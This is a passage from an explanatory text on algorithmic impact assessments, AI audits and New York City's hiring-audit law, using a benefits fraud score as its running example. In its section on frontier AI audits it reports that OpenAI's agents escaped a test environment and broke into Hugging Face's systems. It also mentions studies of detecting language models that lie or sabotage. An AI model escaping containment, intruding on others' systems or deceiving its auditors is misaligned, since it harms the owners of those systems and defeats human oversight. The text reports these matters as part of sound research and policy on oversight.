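San José, California, tried to involve people in this way when it tested software that detected objects in street images, including potholes and illegal dumping but also tents and lived-in vehicles. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the institute worked with the city's privacy office on an assessment that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Someone living in a tent might worry about what the city will do once it knows where the tent is, and would be more likely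 to raise this than an engineer or an official with a questionnaire.

Canada's scheme encourages consultation but does not require it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to expert reviews (2025) recommends involving affected groups where possible. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the questionnaire's 77 mitigation points. A department can get the full deduction without consulting anyone, because it needs only 62 points and the other safeguards are worth 67.

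### Relying on the organisation's good faith

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst attributes two aims to these assessments. The first is to make firms consider a system's social effects early and reduce harm before they build the system. The second is to create a record that policymakers can learn from.

Early reflection depends on the firm, because only the firm knows enough about its system to assess it. A regulator therefore has to leave the firm a good deal of discretion and hope that it cooperates in good faith. But firms want to make money and avoid lawsuits. Selbst expects these motives to shape how they carry out any legal duty, turning an attempt to find harms into a way of managing the firm's own risk. He concludes that early mitigation will be hard to achieve in the short term.

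*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper by the scheme's designers, lists among the merits of impact assessments that they are evidence of due diligence, which can limit an organisation's liability. This gives an organisation a reason to do the assessment. Whether it also gives a reason to do it well depends on how much work a court expects to see. An earlier version of the online questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, came with an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes. If the office could defend itself against the applicant's lawsuit with an hour's work, she would be worse off than if the assessment didn't exist.

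Selbst still favours assessments, because policymakers can learn from the records even when firms comply imperfectly. He also thinks the practice could gradually change the industry's culture, as engineers get used to thinking about social effects and regulators learn how software development works.

Canada's experience gives some support to Selbst's argument about policy. The government drew on the published assessments when it compiled its AI register. After reviewing how the directive worked, it also revised the questionnaire, increasing the number of risk questions from 51 to 65 and giving departments more space to explain a system's effects. Policymakers learn almost nothing about claimants from an assessment that repeats one paragraph six times, but they do learn something about the questionnaire. Evidence for a change of culture is harder to find, and Canada is an imperfect test of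 the argument because its departments need to clear backlogs rather than make a profit.

### The European and American duties

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU's AI Act as product safety legislation at heart. Most of its rules for high-risk systems therefore apply to the developer. But Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*, explains that this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or some kinds of insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI is generally exempt, even though the Act classes that use as high-risk.

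The assessment has six parts. For the fraud score, the benefits office would have to describe:

- how it will use the score in its own procedures;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of what the developer has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the office will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

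This suits the applicant's problem better than a points system, because the office would have to answer the fourth item by naming a group, such as people with irregular earnings, and a harm, such as losing rent money, instead of picking a number from one to four. The office could still write something bland, though. There is also no score, and no answer automatically triggers a stricter duty.

The office must send the results on a standard template to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for a reply. In similar cases, the office may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. This saves work but could bring back the blind spots that a separate assessment by the deployer should correct. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets fines of up to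 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, but the list omits Article 27, so penalties for skipping the assessment depend on national law.

Article 27, like the duty to prepare a technical file, was to apply from August 2026. The Commission's proposal would postpone it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. The European Parliament set out its position on the amending law in its resolution of 16 June 2026, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle*.

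In the United States, federal agencies must complete impact assessments under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum. The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition is narrower than Canada's, which covers any score that an officer sees. A benefits agency could argue that its fraud score isn't covered because it was only one of several things the caseworker considered.

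An agency that uses high-impact AI must assess its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it. The agency must also test the system before use, monitor it afterwards, train its staff, and offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place or stop using the system. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers, but it does not have to publish the assessments.

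### Who can refuse

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, divides an impact assessment into ten components: the source of its legitimacy, the actor and forum, the event that triggers it, its time frame, public access, public consultation, the method, the assessors, the impacts it covers, and the link between harms and redress. Each can fail separately. Canada's scheme, for example, has a clear trigger and good public access, but the department does its own assessment and need not consult the public.

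The schemes differ most in what outsiders can do before a system goes into use.

| Scheme | Who sees the assessment | Who can stop the system before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | That authority |
| Canada's directive | The public | The department's own head at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The market surveillance authority; the public sees a summary from public bodies | Nobody outside the deployer has to approve it |
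| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency officials, and OMB if it asks | The agency itself |

Under Canada's directive, the benefits office's fraud score is Level III, so it would need approval from the office's most senior official but no outside permission. A named person who has to sign may at least ask what happens to people who are wrongly flagged, whereas at HMRC no senior official had to approve removing the payroll check. But the official at the benefits office may also have promised the ministry savings.

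Requiring outside approval for every system has drawbacks. The regulator would need a large staff and might delay useful software for years, while the backlog the software was meant to clear kept growing. Claimants waiting for an underpayment to be corrected also have an interest in speed. Canada reserves outside approval for the highest level, which is reasonable in principle, but the department determines the level by scoring itself.

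Impact assessments do better on two of the other conditions of accountability. They identify the actor, since Canada's questionnaire requires the name of the senior official responsible for the programme, and Article 27 puts the duty on the organisation that will use the system. They can also help set a standard in advance. At Level II, for instance, a Canadian department owes a refused claimant an explanation. But the level doesn't determine how many honest people the office may suspend to catch one fraudulent claim.

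Redress comes mostly from other laws. Canada's directive requires departments to tell people about any existing way to appeal, and the Treasury Board can penalize departments that ignore the directive, but neither measure compensates an applicant who was wrongly denied help with rent.

An assessment is useful as an account only to the extent that its predictions can be checked. A prediction of "moderate impact" can hardly turn out to be wrong. If the office had predicted that the score would flag fewer than 5% of honest claimants in every group, and that no suspension would last more than two weeks, a tribunal could compare both figures with what happened. Canada's directive requires departments to monitor results and publish information on how effective a system is. But departments collect that information themselves, and they have little reason to look for the honest claimants they suspended.

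## Audits

An auditor can compare the forecasts in an impact assessment with what the system did. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an audit to be independent, to have a specific target and stated expectations, and to aim at accountability.

Auditors count as independent if they work separately from the team that built the system, so a company's own employees can qualify. The target has to be a real product, model or dataset, or a close stand-in for one. The expectations can be as loose as a set of ethical principles or as exact as a maximum error rate. An audit differs from ordinary testing in its purpose. An engineer who measures the fraud score's error rate to improve it is testing, but it would be an audit if a colleague from another department measured the same rate to judge whether the company should sell the software.

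### What auditors examine

Some audits check a process. A process auditor would ask the fraud score's developer whether someone wrote a datasheet, who approved the cut-off and whether anyone reviewed the test results. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, works this way. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that the certification covers an organisation's governance and paperwork, not the behaviour of any system in use.

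A performance audit measures what the software does. Robot Laura, a system in Brazilian hospitals, predicts which patients will deteriorate. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, tested it on 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alarms were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. By the auditors' criterion, it also missed too many of the younger women who were in danger.

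An investigation of a deployed system starts with how people use it, so it can find misuse that a test of the software's accuracy cannot. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed a facial recognition system to search only for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations challenged the system in court, and the court ordered technical examinations. These showed that someone had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the court declared it unconstitutional.

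The benefits office could need all three kinds of audit. A process audit might confirm that the developer took every step it promised, and a performance audit could measure how often the score flags honest people with irregular earnings. But an auditor would have to visit the office or read its case files to discover that caseworkers were suspending payments because of a flag alone.

### Who does the audit

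*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) distinguishes first-party audits by an organisation's own staff, second-party audits by a contractor, and third-party audits by outsiders who have no contract with the organisation.

| | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for the fraud score | A separate team at the developer | A consultancy that the developer hires | A journalist, a researcher or a claimants' group |
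| Access | Usually the fullest | Whatever the contract allows | Often only the outputs, unless a court or statute compels more |
| Independence | Weak, since the developer pays their salaries | Depends on who chooses the auditor and sets the scope | Strong, though a company can sue or cut off access |
| Power to publish | Rarely without the employer's consent | Set by the contract | Usually free to publish |

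Their survey supports this picture, though each group was small. None of the first-party auditors reported lacking access to data or technical details they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results. Of all the auditors surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that the organisation did not make.

Birhane and colleagues instead call anyone with a contract an internal auditor. One reason may be the control a client can keep over the audit. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its assessments, decided the scope itself, and put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics then accused the company of misrepresenting the findings. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, was more open and let its contractors examine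 its code and publish their methods and results in full. But it marketed the study as a third-party audit, and other researchers objected because the company had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors.

The categories also fit badly when somebody else pays for the audit. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit of Robot Laura, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it a second-party audit in their text and a third-party audit in their summary table.

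### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues also set out a procedure for a company's own auditors and illustrate it with two imaginary clients of a software consultancy. One runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
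| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Product requirements and statement of principles, from the product team; ethical review and social impact assessment, from the auditors |
| Mapping | Find out who is building what, and list possible failures | Map of the people involved, overview of the engineering, interview findings, first version of the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
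| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Updated failure analysis, plan for reducing the risks, design history file, summary report |

During scoping, the auditors read plans and hardly touch the software. The photo booth seems likely, at worst, to annoy or exclude a customer, whereas an error in the child-abuse tool could break up a family or lead to a child's death. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not recognise their own assumptions.

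In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. The photo booth might not work for autistic people, or for people whose culture favours a serious expression in photographs. False alarms from the child-abuse tool could overwhelm staff and separate families that would have recovered. The interviews matter because decisions that are each sensible can together produce a harmful product. At HMRC, interviews like these might have revealed that a workshop had dropped the payroll check.

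The auditors then collect the documents. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that the training images are fairly balanced between men and women, but nearly 78% are of people aged 45 or under. The model card warns against treating a smile as a sign of happiness. If records are missing, the auditors can make the product team write them or write them themselves. Writing them themselves is risky because they would be relying on their own reconstruction of events they had not witnessed.

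The auditors then test for the possible failures on the list. They design images to confuse the smile detector and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. For the child-abuse tool, they invent varied family profiles to see whether it associates risk with race or poverty.

In the reflection stage, the consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, make customers opt in, and then approve it. It might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool. The design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, collects the records so that somebody can later reconstruct the main decisions.

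Raji and colleagues concede other limits besides the conflict of interest already described. Their procedure does not cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. Software teams also work faster and write less down than aircraft makers, which leaves auditors with less to examine. Safety engineers usually define how much risk is tolerable, but an auditor who finds that the photo booth works less well for older customers has no comparable rule for how large a difference is acceptable. Both clients are also fictional, so the paper shows what a careful audit would produce, but not whether a company under pressure to launch would act on it.

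### When EU developers may assess themselves

The EU's AI Act gives first-party checks legal force. Before a developer sells a high-risk system, the system must undergo a "conformity assessment" to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including public benefits, hiring, education and credit scoring, Article 43 requires the developer to carry out the assessment itself.

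The developer checks its quality-management system against the Act, examines its technical file, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the AI system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their developers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, a "notified body", an organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the system. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws require, which often involves a notified body.

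The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment, at least for an initial period, because outside certifiers have little experience with these risks. This is reasonable, and a shortage of qualified certifiers could delay useful software for months. The signed declaration also gives regulators something to enforce. But the developer of the fraud score would decide for itself whether flagging 12% of honest people with irregular earnings met the Act's requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy". A regulator might disagree only after the office had suspended many of them.

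### Finding a wrong prediction target

The developer's own tests can also miss a mistake in what the software predicts. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied the classic example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which examined software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. They obtained the risk scores and medical records of almost 50,000 Black and white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its care programme.

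Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients around the cut-off for automatic selection had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated this as a measure of how ill the patient was. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

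The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They contacted the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together, they changed the target to a combination of health and cost, and the disparity in illness fell by 84%.

This software would have passed a performance audit that compared predicted with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had medical records as well as scores, so they could ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

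An Eticas audit in 2019 and 2020 found a similar fault in a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Of the five candidate targets, the model could predict this one best. Many abused children never enter such a programme because it is full, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the system directed caseworkers to children who resembled its past cases rather than to those in most danger. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of the training data.

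Obermeyer and colleagues published their audit in a leading journal, and the manufacturer worked with them on a correction. Eticas delivered its audit report in March 2020, but the institutions that had commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings six years later without naming the country, and they don't know whether anyone adopted the recommendations.

The fraud score could have the same weakness, since it predicts what past investigators would have concluded and not whether a claimant is honest.

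### Access, data and computing power

Outside auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies usually resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each of these three resources helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their level of access to the model, the number of queries they could make, and their size, which served as the measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, an auditor received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's confidence in each answer, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate steps of the calculation.

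One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Data mattered more than access for this task. For all but the smallest auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough of the model's answers can calculate the gap from them.

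Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer that answered some queries with the model's response to another input, chosen to look plausible. Auditors who saw only the answers did no better than chance at detecting the substitution, however many answers they collected. They did better when they could also see the model's confidence and its hidden layers, which are harder to fake convincingly.

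The third task was to tell when a large language model was lying. The researchers scored each auditor on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that it rated every lie as more suspicious than every honest reply. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers, auditors averaged 0.90. With one hidden layer visible, they averaged 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Seeing more layers improved scores little. But these auditors had learned to recognise one kind of lie. On other kinds, even the auditors with the most data and full access averaged 0.67, and extra access or data sometimes lowered scores.

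Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another, which is encouraging for the benefits applicant. To show that the score treats people with irregular earnings badly, an expert would mainly need a large number of past claims, with their scores and outcomes. The office holds these, so the tribunal might not have to decide whether the developer's model is a trade secret. But if the expert suspected the developer of supplying doctored scores, she would need to see more of the model.

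The exact numbers may not carry over to real audits. The first two tasks used small artificial models with five inputs each, and the auditors learned from examples with known correct answers, which someone investigating an unfamiliar system rarely has. Obermeyer's team also would not have learned from more access that cost was the wrong target.

### Audits at frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because a company can control its public product well and still use a riskier model internally or leave its model files exposed to theft.

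Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit takes weeks or a few months, covers one system, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. Level 2 takes at least several months and adds internal records, interviews across the company and a partial view of the models' workings. At level 3, auditors would stay for years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything that concerned them. Level 4 would be continuous and thorough enough to detect deliberate deception. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

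Practice fell well short of this in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, tested a model once, and depended on the company's goodwill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues counted this review among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. Earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had said that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything.

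Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have a stake in the idea, but they also know from experience what companies refuse to show them.

METR's next pilot covered several companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It had also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment summarising a footnote, companies could leave the process silently at any time, and METR had set a "relatively high bar" for disputing redactions.

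In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 28 July, METR published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer, and the access it might need. The only outside investigation of the break-in, which METR reported in August, was much narrower. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

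OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. Such control is common, and according to Brundage and colleagues, companies that share confidential information with assessors can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose that a company be able to correct factual errors but have no undue influence on the conclusions. Under this proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

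Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction in an audit report protects the public, by removing a password or a recipe for a weapon, or protects the company, by removing the one paragraph that explains a failure. Letting a regulator read the full report would help.

Another approach is to embed evaluators in the company they evaluate. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who get significant access, with a larger body of third-party auditors, who are more independent but see less. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem that nobody had thought to include in a list of seven questions, but would have more to lose by offending the company.

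New laws may make outside audits more common. Goyal and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that would set audit requirements for frontier AI companies. Existing law can require much less. California makes these companies report "critical safety incidents", but defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not count. If a new law let each company hire its own auditor, the audits would be second-party. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, whose collapse showed the danger of auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend an official body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

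The benefits applicant would gain little directly from any of this. Brundage and colleagues focus on companies that develop frontier models and leave out those that only use them. Even if the fraud score ran on an audited model, someone would still have to examine the score and how the office uses it.

### Which audits lead to consequences

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of selected journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They looked at what happened after the audits, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a new policy or a change to the audited system.

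They found that audits by journalists had the greatest effects. An algorithm for allocating livers to transplant patients, which had favoured rich, urban patients, was abolished after an investigation by the news outlet The Markup. Journalists' findings about discriminatory advertising on Facebook contributed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required the company to stop using one of its tools for housing adverts. Campaigners and lawyers also had clear successes. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order in Idaho that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped to end the Home Office's use of software that sorted visa applications.

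The effects of audits by academics and consultancies were often unclear. HireVue, for example, stopped using facial analysis, but it announced the change only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Academic auditors also often only measured problems. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm. Important exceptions included Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face recognition, which led companies to improve their systems.

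Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits had more effect when the auditors named a specific company, demanded a specific change, and worked with the people harmed or with someone who could apply pressure. These factors mattered more than the timing of the audit or the type of auditor. This is plausible and fits the Idaho case, where the campaigners could go to court. But the review can't show how often each kind of audit succeeds. For journalism, it relied on ProPublica and The Markup, which are prominent partly because their investigations had results. A consultancy, by contrast, may privately persuade a client to fix a fault.

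In much of the world, audits can do little for accountability because few are done. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past ten years, or ten to fifteen by a strict definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They may have missed some, particularly in local languages or government archives, but the shortage is too large for that to explain.

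Lack of access is one reason. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about people across government databases, but was refused access and could publish only its methods and its findings on human rights. Galdon Clavell and Magaard mainly blame lack of money, and want development banks and charities to fund AI projects only if the projects include an independent evaluation. As auditors, they would benefit from this, but their evidence suggests that it could work, since a funder arranged access for both the Robot Laura and the child-welfare audits. Only one of those reports became public, so funders would also have to insist on publication.

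### What auditors need from others

Of the five conditions of accountability, audits most improve the account, because someone other than its author tests it. The developer states in the model card that the score flags 12% of honest people with irregular earnings. An auditor could find that the true figure at this office is 20%, or that the office uses a later version of the software. An audit can also help identify the actor, if it shows who chose the cut-off and who let caseworkers suspend payments based on a flag alone.

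The auditor also needs a standard to test against, and AI often has none. Only 7% of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. One internal auditor told them, "There are literally no standards." Without agreed standards, a weak audit can make a poor system look respectable, which critics call audit-washing.

Most auditors also cannot make anyone act on their findings. The court in Buenos Aires could order an examination and then rule on the result, which is why that case went so far. A consultancy that found the fraud score unreliable could only tell its client. A regulator could fine the office, but the fine would not restore the applicant's payments. That would require the auditors to identify the people affected and somebody to make the office reopen their cases.

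A legislature can provide some of what is missing by requiring audits and specifying what they must measure. New York City did this for hiring software in 2021.

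## A legal duty to audit: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The City Council passed it by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The law sets no minimum result for the audit, so an employer can comply while using a tool that strongly favours one group.

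### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the rules reproduced with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), software meets this condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's judgement.

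Suppose a Manhattan hotel ranks applicants by combining a software score with an interview mark. The hotel needs an audit if the score counts for 60% of the total, but probably not if the two count equally, because the score then doesn't outweigh the interview. This test is narrower than the one in Canada's directive. Employers don't have to audit software that hardly affects their decisions, but outsiders can't see how much weight a score carries, and managers may rely on it more than the hotel's policy allows.

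The law covers early-stage screening, even if a person makes the final choice. It does not cover searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Software that determines who hears about a vacancy can therefore fall outside the law.

### What the auditor calculates

The employer must make sure the tool is audited. The vendor, the company that developed or sells the tool, may commission an audit for its customers, but the employer remains responsible. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and hire the auditor, so these are normally second-party audits. DCWP does not approve auditors.

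The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If the hotel's tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men for interview, the calculation is:

- Selection rate for women: 60 / 200 = 0.30
- Selection rate for men: 100 / 250 = 0.40
- Impact ratio for women: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Women are therefore three quarters as likely as men to get an interview. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

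The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. One of the city's examples shows why the combinations matter. An employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for women is 0.82. But the ratio for Asian women is only 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The city presents this as an example of a valid audit, and Local Law 144 would not stop the employer from continuing to use the tool.

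Ratios for small groups are unstable. In another official example, 17 of about 2,570 applicants are Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This exclusion is statistically sensible, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

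The auditor normally uses records of how the tool has treated real applicants, and may combine records from several employers. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own records. Combining records can hide a problem at one employer, as these invented figures show.

| Records | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
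| The hotel | 60 of 200 | 100 of 250 | 0.75 |
| Other employers | 800 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 860 of 2,200 | 900 of 2,250 | 0.98 |

The hotel could publish the 0.98 even if the other employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

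### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, because the auditor is not allowed to guess either from other information. The summary must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

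At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes this as a right to "opt out", but the rules state that employers don't have to provide an alternative.

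An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days of use could cost up to $44,000. Failures to notify candidates are also separate violations. These penalties could matter to a small firm, but a large one might find them cheaper than changing how it hires.

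### No passing score

The hotel's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, the threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American employment law. A ratio below the threshold may be evidence of discrimination but doesn't prove it. The city borrowed the calculation from federal guidelines without adopting the threshold, and DCWP's guidance confirms that Local Law 144 requires no specific action in response to the results. The hotel must still obey other laws against discrimination, and a rejected candidate might use the published ratio as evidence under them. DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

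A good ratio is little evidence that the tool can recognise a good employee. If the hotel chose candidates by lottery, its ratios would be close to 1 given enough applicants. The auditor does not have to compare the tool's choices with later job performance, or check whether it judged any one applicant correctly. The required calculations also do not cover age or disability.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective outside audit must reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it. It proposes that the auditor work from a public list of conditions, all of which the system must meet. Each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to form an "unambiguous opinion" on it from the available evidence. An auditor could say definitely whether the hotel had calculated its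 ratio correctly, but the law gives no basis for judging whether 0.75 is acceptable.

All six authors have ties to BABL AI, a company that performs these audits. They know the practical problem well and have a commercial interest in clearer criteria, since auditors may be liable for giving false assurance. They prefer a procedure in which the audited company tests its own system and the auditor checks the evidence, so that auditors don't judge their own tests. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

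The argument about verdicts is convincing, but auditors can't solve the problem alone. If lawmakers set no limit on how unequal the results may be, an auditor who applies the law can only certify that somebody did the required tests properly. If the law set a fixed threshold of, say, 0.8, employers could aim for 0.81 and stop there, but a regulator would at least know when to intervene.

### When a missing audit proves nothing

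Few employers published anything at first. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding only five companies' results after searching and asking lawyers and auditors for tips. Wright, Muenster and colleagues then ran a larger search, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and recorded what a job applicant would experience. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

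The study can't show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might use no hiring software, might give its software too little weight for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law. In all three cases, an outsider would find no audit on the employer's website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and blame the law for giving employers so much discretion over whether it applies to them.

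The same discretion can distort the published results. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that the students found were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups roughly equally, but an employer that received a poor result could also stop using the tool, or give its score less weight and decide that it no longer needed to publish. The public audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. They were also of limited benefit to applicants because they were hard to find and use.

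Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers gave up the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. This may have protected applicants from bad software, but it may also have sent them back to human screeners, whom nobody has to audit.

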